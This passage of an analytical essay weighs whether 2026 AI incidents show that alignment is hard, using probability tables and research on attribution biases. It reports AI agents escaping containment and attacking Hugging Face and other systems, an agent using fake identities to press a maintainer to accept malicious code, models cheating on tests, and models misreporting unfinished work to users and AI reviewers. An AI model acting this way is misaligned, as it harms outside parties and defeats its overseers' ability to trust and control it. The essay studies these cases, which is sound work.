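| Agents attacked another company | 73% | 68% | 89% |
| The same, and containment was weak | 73% | 68% | 100% |
| The same, and training was careless too | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Containment was weak but training was careful | 92% | 0% | 100% |

Learning that containment was weak leaves the probability that alignment is hard at 73%, because weak containment makes an escape eight times as likely whether alignment is hard or easy. Even if the security practitioners are right about every precaution that OpenAI neglected, that gives us no reason to think alignment is easier than the attack suggested.

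They could reply that a company that neglects containment probably neglects training too. This is reasonable, but the effect is small. Even if the news raised the probability of careless training to 80%, the probability that alignment is hard would fall only to 70%.

The evidence about training matters more. OpenAI has acknowledged that it rewarded cheating during training, so the 92% in the last row is hard to defend, and 64% is more reasonable. The figure drops to about 53% if the training made cheating nearly as likely on an easy problem as on a hard one. The attack is therefore only modest evidence that alignment is hard, unless we already have reason to think that better training would have made little difference.

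The 700 attackers provide less evidence than 700 independent attackers would, because nearly all were copies of one model and they were reading the same messages. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never found the message board. Of the 533 that were already active on it when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. The model therefore behaved consistently in that situation, but we can't tell from this how another model would have behaved.

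After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily its models break into other systems during ExploitGym. It found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make this behavior more than a hundred times less frequent. Simple measures are more likely to work this well if alignment is easy. But these measures restrain the model from outside and don't show that it is no longer willing to cheat. If the number of attackers had fallen by the same factor, about seven would have remained, and it took only one agent to start the message board.

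The same figures show why Kapoor and Narayanan want to put money into control. If OpenAI kept both its careless training and its weak containment, the chance of another successful attack over a similar period would be 61%. Strong containment alone would cut this to 8% without making alignment any easier. Mowshowitz would object that stronger models will find more ways out. If half of all attempts one day got past strong containment, the chance would rise back to 38%. He therefore disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan mainly about whether containment can keep up with capability. The July attack is little evidence on this because OpenAI's containment was much weaker than the best available.

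### The autumn of 2026

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate testing and safeguards had let the agents escape. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* noted that no court had tested the allegations. If the state wins, we will learn more about OpenAI's conduct but probably little about how hard alignment is.

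The complaint also alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent escaped its test environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, compared with more than a week in July, but the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. In August the company had said it expected staff to pause any activity that triggered the most severe alerts unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If this alert was in that category, OpenAI had become much better at detecting incidents but hadn't met its own standard for responding to them.

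The September episode is also a little more evidence that alignment is hard, because an agent was still trying to get out after OpenAI had put more effort into alignment training. How much it adds depends on whether that agent's model had received the new training, and OpenAI hadn't publicly identified the model.

At an event in Miami on 4 November, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, still put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at "close to zero", according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). He was defending open models, which his company hosts, so he had a commercial interest in sounding calm. His estimate is also of the overall risk, not of how hard alignment is.

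### What would settle the question

The question is whether a careful developer using known training methods would get the same behaviour. This developer would repair or remove as many broken tasks as it could, reward agents for reporting tasks they couldn't do, and stop rewarding solutions that broke the rules. It would then test the finished model on hacking tasks, some of them impossible, in an environment with no real connection to the outside world, and count how often the model tried to get out.

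Suppose the probability that alignment is hard, given an attack by carelessly trained agents, is 64%. It would rise to about 96% if the carefully trained model also tried to attack outside systems, and fall to 43% if it didn't.

OpenAI has begun to make some of these changes. It is rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is broken, and building training exercises that teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. But it designed this training around the faults it found in July, so good behaviour in a repeat of the test would be weak evidence that the training had worked. The models would also need to behave well in situations the training hadn't covered, and when they had no reason to suspect a test.

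Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on the original research model, because OpenAI has locked it away. Even Wijk and colleagues couldn't query it during their investigation. But outsiders could still learn a lot from its training records if OpenAI allowed it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate how the motives behind the most serious ones arose from training and deployment, ideally with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work. For the Hugging Face attack, investigators could sample the cases in which OpenAI's training rewarded cheating and check how many an ordinary review would have caught. If it would have caught most of them, carelessness explains much of why the agents attempted the attack. If even careful reviewers would have missed most of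 them, other companies are probably rewarding the same behaviour without knowing it.

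## Comparing developers, tasks and years to separate the causes

We can rarely tell from a single incident whether the developer or the problem is to blame, but comparing it with other cases can help. In 1967 the American psychologist Harold Kelley described how people make such comparisons in everyday life. Suppose a student fails a maths exam. If most of her classmates also failed, she does well in other subjects and she fails the retake, the exam was probably hard. If her classmates passed and she keeps failing other subjects, the cause is more likely to be something about her. If she easily passes the retake, she may just have been ill on the day.

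A few years later another American psychologist, Bernard Weiner, and his colleagues sorted people's explanations of success and failure into ability, effort, task difficulty and luck. Only ability and effort belong to the person, and only ability and difficulty tend to stay the same from one attempt to the next. For an AI developer, ability is roughly competence, and effort depends on the company's character and on how much time and money it gives to safety. Luck includes accidents such as a badly configured test.

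Kelley's comparisons work only if the people we compare differ in the trait that might explain the result. If nobody in a class studied, the fact that everyone failed is little evidence that the exam was hard. The same problem comes up repeatedly when we compare AI companies.

### Whether other developers fail too

Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all entered real systems in 2026, and they sometimes behaved similarly. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes how agents on the German wiki posed as one of its administrators by using a username with a Cyrillic letter in place of a nearly identical Latin one. In July an Anthropic model invented several people to vouch for malicious code it had written. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models separately, so a mistake peculiar to one company can't easily explain both cases.

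Cheating in tests is just as widespread. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found it in every model it tested on hacking exercises, and the models didn't reliably report it when asked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports 475 runs per model, so GPT-5.4 cheated in about 67 runs, too many to be chance. But all five models came from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the tests don't show whether other developers' models cheat.

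The break-ins are also less independent than a list of four companies suggests, because each company disclosed incidents from tests that Irregular oversaw. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* notes that Anthropic found three such cases in a review of 141,006 test runs and attributed them to an outside tester's misconfiguration.

In the four-case table, averaged over careful and careless developers, an incident has a 75% chance of occurring if the problem is hard and a 27.5% chance if it is easy. Four independent incidents at four developers would raise the probability of a hard problem from 50% to 98%. If competition makes the developers either all careful or all careless, with even odds, the probability rises only to 93%. If the shared tester also means that we have only two separate incidents, it falls to 82%. If we also know that all the developers are careless, it falls to 76%. That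 is still a substantial increase from 50%, but one incident alone would have raised the probability to 73%.

The containment failures show that agreement between cases can be misleading. OpenAI, Irregular and AISI all ran tests in which agents could reach real systems, and each noticed the problem late, or not at all while it was happening. Kelley's reasoning would imply that containing agents is hard, but AISI already used finer network controls in all its other tests, so it knew how to do better. It had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk, and it admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Commercial competition can't be the whole explanation either, because AISI is a government body with no product to sell. Several organisations apparently made the same mistake about how capable their agents had become.

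Developers' failures at alignment could also have a shared cause of this kind. The leading companies all reward models for completing tasks, and all of them have seen models learn to cheat. If a quite different way of training would avoid this, their common failure shows that one approach is hard to make safe, but it doesn't show that alignment in general is hard.

### The British institute's 122 runs

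Companies disclose incidents at different rates, so we can't compare them by counting incidents. A fairer comparison is for one tester to give different companies' models the same task. AISI did this in July 2026, though it hadn't set out to compare the models' behaviour. It published the results on 4 August, the same day a second testing organisation disclosed further cases involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

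AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI had given them internet access and turned off the filters that normally block hacking. In ten runs, agents went beyond the challenge and acted against real people or organisations, 19 times in all. In the worst case, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used fake identities to press one of them to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

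| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Mythos 5 misbehaved about seven times as often per run as Sol, so its larger number of runs explains little of the difference. If the two models were equally prone to misbehave and every run were independent, Mythos 5 would do this much worse only about 2% of the time.

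However, the runs weren't independent. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort. It also left messages on the code-sharing site GitHub offering to work with other agents on the challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. If only four of the nine Mythos 5 runs had gone wrong independently, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 25% of the time.

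The comparison has other weaknesses. Some runs had a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without breaking the rules. If Mythos 5 received that prompt more often, the comparison is unfair to it, although some agents misbehaved even with the correct prompt. A more capable model can also do more things that a tester would record as misconduct. An agent that can't write convincing malicious code may look well behaved because it gave up. AISI also couldn't be certain when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

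Even so, we wouldn't expect this result if the more safety-minded company reliably got the better-behaved model. Suppose someone was 70% confident that Anthropic's models behave better than OpenAI's in such tests, and thought this result was four times as likely if they were wrong as if they were right. Their confidence should fall to about 37%. They should change their mind much less about ordinary use, because AISI tested both models on a single kind of task, with their filters off.

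The reason Anthropic's extra care didn't help affects what we can conclude about how hard alignment is. Anthropic may have put that care into other things, such as keeping Claude from helping people build weapons. Or it may have put the care into preventing exactly this kind of behaviour and failed, which would be much stronger evidence that alignment is hard because the developer was careful.

### Whether better grades go with better behaviour

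A wider comparison requires a measure of how careful each company is. The best-known one is probably the *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. For the latest edition, published in July 2026, seven experts, including Stuart Russell and David Krueger, graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The index uses evidence up to 3 June, so that summer's incidents couldn't have influenced the grades.

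We can compare the grades with tests that the AI safety company Gray Swan published in December. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures, among other things, how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. The table combines Gray Swan's own figures with others from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

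| Developer | Safety grade (score out of 4.3) | How often its models cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5) |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 1.1% (GPT-6.2 Sol) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 18.6% (Gemini 4 Hydrogen), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

Better grades go with better behaviour, but only roughly. OpenAI and Anthropic have the two highest grades, and their models took the first seven places in Gray Swan's test. Of those two companies, the one with the higher grade did worse, as it did in AISI's runs. The gap between Google's best and worst models is about 55 percentage points, larger than the gap between xAI's model and the best one in the table. Google's general attitude to safety can't explain a gap among its own three models.

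The rough agreement doesn't show that caution produces good behaviour. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also have more money and more experienced researchers than most of the others, so the grades may reflect competence. Some of the agreement also arises because the index's 37 indicators include several tests of how safely the models behave.

The index may even measure the difficulty of alignment unintentionally. All nine companies did badly on "existential safety", which covers their plans for keeping control of much more capable AI. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F. A company could get a low grade because it hasn't tried to make a plan, or because nobody knows how to make one that would convince the panel. If we used those grades to blame alignment failures on the companies rather than on the difficulty of the problem, we would risk the same circular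 reasoning as when we judge alignment researchers by their lack of results.

The larger problem for Kelley's comparison is that the best overall grade is a C+. In the four-case table, a careful developer's failure would raise the probability of a hard problem to 92%, but by the panel's standards we have never seen a careful developer, only companies that range from mediocre to very poor. When all of them fail at something, the problem may be hard, or they may all be putting in too little effort.

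Kelley's first comparison also applies to the companies' conduct. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own, like Anthropic, which dropped its pledge. Many people saw Anthropic's decision as a fact about Anthropic, but when four companies do the same thing, the pressure they share is a better explanation than the character of any one of them. This doesn't excuse them, but it means that replacing one company's leaders might change less than we hope.

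### Success at other tasks

The companies that struggle with alignment are very good at making AI more capable. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software flaws across virtually every major operating system and browser, sometimes for under $50 a run. In Weiner's terms, the ability to build such a system mostly rules out a lack of general ability as the reason for the struggle with alignment, which leaves effort and the difficulty of the task.

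It doesn't rule out that developers lack some more specific ability. A company could have thousands of excellent engineers and hardly anyone with the theoretical talent that Wentworth thinks alignment needs. Progress in capabilities is also easier to measure than progress in alignment, as it was for the engineers who built GPT-4.

The two tasks are more closely linked than maths and history are for a student. The training that makes models better at long tasks can also teach them to cheat, so a company's success in improving its models at long tasks may partly explain its failure to stop them cheating.

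Other safety tasks are a better comparison. Gray Swan also tested how well agents resist prompt injection. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts in 2.3% of cases, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. So Google can train a model to resist prompt injection better than the others tested, yet some of its models cheat far more often than OpenAI's. That looks more like a difference in priorities than a lack of ability, though the prompt injection and cheating results come from different models.

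If some developers nearly eliminate a failure and others don't, the failure can't be very hard to avoid with current methods. Cheating on ordinary tasks now fits this pattern, with rates ranging from 0.8% to 62.8%, so Grok's 50.9% is mostly evidence about xAI. Cheating on very hard or impossible tasks may be different, because every model AISI tested attempted it in hacking exercises and no company has publicly shown that it can prevent cheating on such tasks.

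### Whether the failures recur

OpenAI's agents misbehaved repeatedly in 2026. According to 80,000 Hours, they attacked the software service RubyGems about two months before they attacked Hugging Face. They were cheating on the German wiki in May and June, and in September another agent escaped during training. These incidents are too frequent to be bad luck, which leaves the developer's ability, its effort and the difficulty of alignment as possible causes. The best way to separate effort from the other two is to see what happens when a developer tries harder.

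Targeted effort seems to reduce known failures. One group of researchers tested how often models violated Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Claude Sonnet 4, which had no special training on the constitution, violated it about 15% of the time. Its successor, Sonnet 4.5, also had no such training but got other improvements, and its rate was about 7.3%. The researchers believe Anthropic began special character training with Opus 4.5, whose rate was 4.4%. The rates for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 were 2.9% and 1.9%.

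The researchers also tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were not trained to follow Anthropic's constitution, and found rates of 15% and 12.4%. This suggests that Claude improved because of what Anthropic did, not just because newer models understand rules better. But about half of the improvement from Sonnet 4 came before the special training, so we shouldn't credit all of it to that training.

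OpenAI also reports progress. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI acknowledged that models' awareness of being tested limits what such results can show. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the company had released the two models less than two months apart and had plausibly trained them in similar ways, so a real improvement would have required it to correct serious failures very quickly, using methods it had not used on Sol. These doubts were reasonable but rested partly on guesses about training that only OpenAI could confirm.

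Gray Swan, an outside tester, later found very little cheating in the next versions of both models, which makes it more plausible that OpenAI has made real progress. These results don't settle the argument about the original Astra. They also come from ordinary tasks, whereas the agents in July cheated mainly when their tasks were impossible.

Known failures are becoming less frequent, but the remaining ones may be getting worse. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites several sources reporting that models now use longer, more complicated cheats and reason explicitly about how to fool the person or program grading them. Companies are also running far more agents. If the rate of serious misbehaviour fell to a tenth while the number of agents rose a hundredfold, there would be ten times as many incidents. So alignment could be getting easier by one reasonable measure while the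 danger increases.

### Greenblatt's experience with Claude

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt described some of the same Claude models much less favorably in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He wrote that they oversell their work, play down problems, often claim to have finished when they haven't, and quite commonly cheat on very hard tasks without making that clear. He based this mostly on Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which had violated the constitution less than 5% of the time in the tests described above.

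For example, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and try some variations. It often skipped substantial parts and didn't mention this in its report. When he asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it immediately admitted that it hadn't. He said he would consider a human colleague who behaved like these models "pathologically dishonest", though he didn't think the models had a coherent plan to deceive anyone.

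Much of the disagreement between Greenblatt's experience and the test results probably comes from the kind of work he gave the models. He often has agents work alone for a long time on research that is difficult to check, which isn't how most people use Claude. His account is also one experienced user's impression, supported by what others have told him, rather than a measured rate. But the disagreement is what we would expect if developers mainly fix the faults they can measure. Greenblatt thinks the main cause is training that rewards work for looking good to a grader who can't easily tell whether it is good.

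He found Opus 4.6 significantly better than 4.5 at finishing its work, and he expected more progress. For tasks as hard to check as his own, he gave about a 70% chance that the problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would be virtually gone. But he thought it very likely that similar problems would persist on the tasks that are hardest to check, where even human experts often disagree.

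Greenblatt treats all this as evidence about the companies as well as the models. Anthropic's reports on Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had led him to expect much better behaviour. He thinks the company had partly fitted its training to its own tests, and that commercial incentives may also have contributed. The gap between the reports and his experience is therefore evidence of haste and possibly of a lack of candour. It is also evidence that alignment is hard, since even a candid and patient developer would need some way to measure what its tests miss.

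### Why fixing visible faults may not be enough

Developers fix a fault by noticing it, changing the training and testing again. This works well as long as someone can tell good behaviour from bad. Most alignment researchers worry about systems whose work people can't reliably judge, and developers can't use this method on faults they don't notice. Few people doubted that developers can remove faults they can see, and fixing a hundred faults this way would show only that.

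The method can even make hidden faults more likely. Suppose that 60% of a developer's training runs would produce a model that openly misbehaves, 30% a model that behaves well, and 10% a model that misbehaves only where the tests can't detect it. The developer keeps the first model that passes the tests. This cuts the chance of open misbehaviour from 60% to zero, but raises the chance of a hidden fault from 10% to 25%. Greenblatt argues similarly that developers keep the training methods whose models look best in use, and that a model scheming for power has a reason to look good there.

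How worrying this is depends on the 10% figure, and nobody knows the true value. If hidden faults are rare and usually come with visible ones, removing the visible faults will also remove most of the hidden ones. Garriga-Alonso hopes this is the case. It is a reasonable guess about today's models, but it becomes less reasonable as models learn to recognise tests.

Asking another AI to check the work helps only partly. Greenblatt found that agents' write-ups sometimes convinced AI reviewers that the agents had done things they hadn't, occasionally even when he had told the reviewers to look for that kind of cheating. In some cases the runs that cheated got less done but looked better to the reviewer. A developer that trained its models on such reviews would reward cheating.

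Researchers could measure the problem by giving models work that reviewers find hard to check but whose true quality the researchers know. They might plant errors in a long proof or dataset, ask the model to find them, and compare its report with the list of planted errors. If newer models became honest about such work as quickly as about easily checked work, that would be good evidence that the progress of the past two years will carry over. Greenblatt's impression in April was that models were getting better at making their work look good faster than at doing it, especially where the work was hard to check.

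## Errors people make when they update on developers' performance

### Judging a decision by its result

Once people know how a decision turned out, they find it hard to remember that sensible decisions can turn out badly and reckless ones can turn out well. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. The students gave this decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all pairs of cases that differed only in the result, they rated the success higher 44% of the time and the failure higher 9%.

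Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether results ought to count. Seven said no, though all seven had shown the bias. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one result. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure. Most of them thought results should count, so for them the effect may have been partly deliberate. But the 44 who thought results shouldn't count also rated the decision higher after a success.

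Results are fair evidence of how good a decision was when we don't know what the developer knew. A bad result then suggests that there were warnings, which is why an incident in the four-case table raises the probability of a careless developer from 50% to 68%. Once we know what the developer knew and did, we can judge its decision without the result.

OpenAI made at least two decisions that look bad after the Hugging Face attack. One was to switch off the filters that stop its models from hacking. Beth Barnes of METR, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, thought OpenAI deserved credit for this, because the public needs to know what such models can do and the company could have avoided the trouble by not looking. The other was to restart the tests two days after finding that agents had taken control of an internal service, which would have been just as poor a decision if the agents had then behaved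 perfectly. To tell the two apart, we can write down what OpenAI knew on 7 July and judge each decision using only that information. Aiyer and colleagues cite research in which drawing people's attention to the decision-maker's intentions reduced their outcome bias.

Outcome bias also makes us learn less than we could about how hard alignment is. If we call a careful developer careless just because it had an incident, we will put the probability that alignment is hard at 64% when it should be 92%. If we call a careless developer careful because it was lucky enough to avoid an incident, we will put that probability at 30% when it should be 17%.

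Hindsight bias is a related error, in which people who know a result overestimate how predictable it was. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it by having students read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who didn't know how the war ended gave a British victory a probability of about 34% on average. Others read the same passage but were told that the British had won, and they said the victory had been about 57% likely. According to Baron and Hershey, people also gave inflated figures when Fischhoff asked what someone who didn't know the result would have said.

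The alarm that OpenAI's staff traced to an ExploitGym run on 27 June now looks like an obvious warning. How careless it was to let the run continue depends partly on how many similar alarms had come to nothing, a number outsiders don't have. The staff had little excuse if there had been only a few, but if there had been hundreds, the mistake was more likely in how OpenAI had set up its monitoring. Hindsight also affects OpenAI's admission that early signals should have led to a faster response, since the company wrote it after the attack. Predictions people wrote down beforehand are much better evidence of what anyone could have foreseen.

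### Mistaking pressure for character

In 1967 the psychologists Edward Jones and Victor Harris had students read essays for or against Fidel Castro's Cuba and guess what the writers really believed, on a scale from 10 (against Castro) to 70 (for him). When the students thought the writers had chosen their own side, they rated the pro-Castro writer at about 60 and the anti-Castro writer at about 17. When they thought the writers had been assigned a side, the essays were hardly any evidence of belief, but the students still rated the two writers at about 44 and 23. This is correspondence bias, the tendency to attribute behaviour to character when the circumstances explain it.

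Rushed safety tests are weaker evidence that an AI company is careless by nature when competition pushes careful companies to rush too. Suppose that without competitors, 60% of careless companies and 10% of careful ones would rush their tests. Seeing a company rush would then raise the probability that it is careless from 50% to 86%. If competition makes 90% of careless companies and 70% of careful ones rush, the same observation raises the probability only to 56%.

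But executives have more freedom than the essay writers did. They chose to join the race, some of them helped start it, and they could leave, though they would have to make sacrifices. Competition therefore explains some of their conduct but doesn't fully excuse it.

This error distorts our forecasts of what companies would do in other circumstances more than it distorts our estimate of how hard alignment is. If rushed work causes an incident, the rush explains it equally well whether the company was greedy or afraid of a competitor. But the reason for the rush matters a lot if governments are considering an agreement like Plan A. Companies that rush only because their competitors do should behave much better once everyone slows down, whereas reckless companies would look for ways around the agreement.

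We can learn more about developers' character from choices that competition doesn't explain. Astral Codex Ten describes protests led by the activist Michael Trazzi, who wanted chief executives to state formally that they would pause if everyone else did. A company that promised this wouldn't have to stop unless its competitors did too, so fear of falling behind is a poor reason to refuse. A refusal is still imperfect evidence of bad character, since some executives had already said something similar informally, and Scott Alexander thought a formal statement might expose a company to an antitrust lawsuit.

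### Disliking the people in charge

The halo effect is the tendency to let a general impression of someone affect our judgement of their separate qualities. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed each of 118 students one of two filmed interviews with the same lecturer, who had a foreign accent. He was warm in one interview and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent more appealing, although these were much the same in both. The students generally denied that liking or disliking him had affected these ratings.

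People who distrust Sam Altman or dislike Elon Musk can make the mistake of judging their companies' engineering by their opinion of the leader. Leaders do affect engineering, since they set budgets and deadlines, and good researchers may refuse to work for someone they don't trust. But a leader's character is indirect evidence, and we often have better evidence from tests of the models. In Gray Swan's tests, xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated about half the time, as Musk's critics might have expected. OpenAI's models cheated less than Anthropic's, which would have surprised many people who admire Anthropic.

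Fiora Starlight's post blamed OpenAI's alignment failures on a "sheer lack of respect for the minds that they're training". This could be a halo effect, but Starlight also tied the failures to how OpenAI trains its models. That made the claim testable, and the prediction that Claude would behave better turned out to be wrong. According to Astral Codex Ten, the more common view was that the leading companies are about equally reckless and OpenAI was unlucky to get the bad publicity first.

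The most direct remedy is to have reviewers rate each model's behavior without knowing which company made it. Where that is impossible, we can list the evidence for each of a developer's qualities, such as honesty and engineering skill, separately. A broken promise is evidence about honesty, so if it is also our main evidence about engineering skill, we need better evidence about skill. Otherwise we may blame bad engineering for failures that good engineers would have had too, and underestimate how hard alignment is.

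### Counting incompetence twice

In the four-case table, learning that a developer is careless raises the chance of an incident from 51% to 70%, while the probability that alignment is hard stays at 50%. But a 70% chance of failure feels like a sign of a hard problem. Suppose someone therefore raises the probability that alignment is hard to 70% as well and works out the chance of an incident again:

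70% × 90% + 30% × 50% = 78%

The extra 8 points come from counting the carelessness twice, since the 90% and 50% are already the chances that a careless developer has an incident if alignment is hard and if it is easy.

People can easily count the risk from racing twice when they use published forecasts. Eli Lifland's estimates imply a 75% risk of a misaligned takeover under Plan D, in which developers race at nearly full speed. Someone might read the 75% as a measure of how hard alignment is, and then add more because companies are racing, even though the 75% already includes that risk.

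We can catch this error by asking what would happen if a careful developer took over the same problem. In the table, a careful developer's chance of an incident is 32.5%. If we raised the probability of a hard problem to 70%, that chance would rise to 43.5%, even though we had learned nothing about the careful developer or about alignment. If bad news about one company's conduct makes us more pessimistic about a careful developer, we should be able to say what we learned from it about the problem.

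### Reading every result one way

An incident raises the probability of a hard problem to 92% if the developer was careful and to 64% if it was careless. Anyone who accepts both increases must also accept that a period without an incident lowers the probability, to 30% and 17% respectively. This follows from a general rule. Before we see a result, our estimate should equal the average of the estimates we might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each result is. When we don't know what the developer is like, there is a 51% chance of an incident and a 49% chance of none, so

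51% × 73% + 49% × 26% = 50%

The first product is the chance that the problem is hard and there is an incident, and the second is the chance that it is hard and there isn't one. These cover every way the problem could be hard, so they must add up to the 50% we started with.

Suppose a pessimist starts at 50% and moves to 73% after an incident, but stays at 50% after a quiet period because a misaligned model might be hiding its faults. Those two estimates average 62%. The pessimist should either have started at 62%, which would make the quiet period good news, or move below 50% when nothing goes wrong. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, recalls overhearing someone say in 2018 that they would accept "empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort", and replies that evidence doesn't work like that.

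An incident and a quiet period don't have to change the estimate by the same amount. Suppose a careful developer has a 10% chance of an incident in a given period if alignment is hard and a 5% chance if it is easy. An incident then raises the probability that alignment is hard from 50% to 67%, while a quiet period lowers it only to 49%. The two updates are consistent because incidents are rare. But small updates add up, and twelve quiet periods in a row would lower the probability to 34% if each were independent evidence. They would count for less if the models had never been given a task with an incentive to misbehave.

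Optimists can break the rule too. If an incident at a careless developer is equally likely whether alignment is hard or easy, then so is a period without one. Someone who dismisses all of Grok's failures as the result of xAI's carelessness therefore can't treat a year without incidents at xAI as a sign that alignment is easy.

Alexander accused the economist Tyler Cowen of finding reassurance in how little harm the Hugging Face attack did. He compared this to feeling the light rain at the edge of a hurricane and concluding that the storm won't be so bad. A mild attack could reasonably reassure someone who had been sure AI agents would attack a company and had feared much worse, but it was bad news for anyone who had doubted they would attack at all.

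Some pessimists took the attack as proof that current alignment methods don't work. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research called this argument invalid, in a post that Astral Codex Ten reproduces. He suspected that OpenAI hadn't given some of the models any alignment training, in which case their behavior wouldn't show that such training fails. Alexander pointed out that this was only a guess. The guess, like a similar one by Simon Willison, fits the already released GPT-5.6 Sol less well. Shlegeris wasn't sure that alignment training would have prevented the attack, but he worried that people concerned about misalignment would claim too much and look foolish later.

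### Updating on what one already expected

The averaging rule also limits how much anyone should expect to change their mind. Carlsmith points out that the chance of our probability for something growing *x* times should never be more than 1 in *x*. If we now think a catastrophe is 10% likely, there should be at most a 20% chance that we will later think it is 50% likely. If the chance were higher, the average of our possible future estimates would be above 10% even if all the other estimates were zero.

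We may still be able to predict which way an estimate will probably move. In an example Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace, someone in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them, so their chance of dying is 8%. If there isn't one, they will see a sign after a mile telling them so. They will probably see no sign, and their estimate will rise to 10%. They can predict this 2-point rise, but it is balanced by the 20% chance that they see the sign and the risk drops to zero. If their estimate instead jumps to 50% when they see no sign, they have made a mistake, either then or earlier.

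Carlsmith thinks he made such a mistake himself. In a 2021 report he put the chance that people would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by 2070 at 65%, and the chance of an AI catastrophe by then at 5%, which implies a risk of about 8% if people do build it. He soon realised that actually facing such a system would frighten him much more than an 8% risk should, and he more than doubled his estimate.

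For a similar reason, Alexander was puzzled that the July attack changed Altman's views, when such an attack should have been "the most bog-standard possible expectation" for anyone who had read about AI risk. If a chief executive gives an attack of this kind a 90% chance and one happens, none of his other probabilities should rise by a factor of more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11. His probability that alignment is hard could rise from 50% to at most 56%. It rises to 73% in the four-case table only because an incident there had a prior probability of just 51%. If Altman changed his mind a lot, he probably hadn't expected the attack.

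Altman said only that he had felt the attack "viscerally", which needn't mean that his beliefs changed much. Carlsmith compares this to young men who go to war knowing that it will be terrible and are still shaken when they see it. Alexander also considered that Altman might be performing concern, and would count that as a small good sign. Even among people who had expected something like the attack, few had predicted that about 1,200 agents would organise themselves on an improvised message board, so that detail could justify a larger update than the break-in alone.

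Before a company releases a model or publishes an incident report, we can guard against these errors by writing down what we expect and how each possible result would change our minds. Afterwards we can see which parts of the news we hadn't expected. But Carlsmith warns against taking this too far. Someone who realises that an old estimate was careless should say "oops" and correct it, even if no new evidence could justify so large a change.

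### Judging an argument by its author

People who judge AI developers by their records should judge the developers' critics by the same standard. Eliezer Yudkowsky is probably the best-known pessimist about alignment, and some people treat his near-certainty that AI will kill everyone as evidence in itself. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of other smart people who have thought about the subject for a long time.

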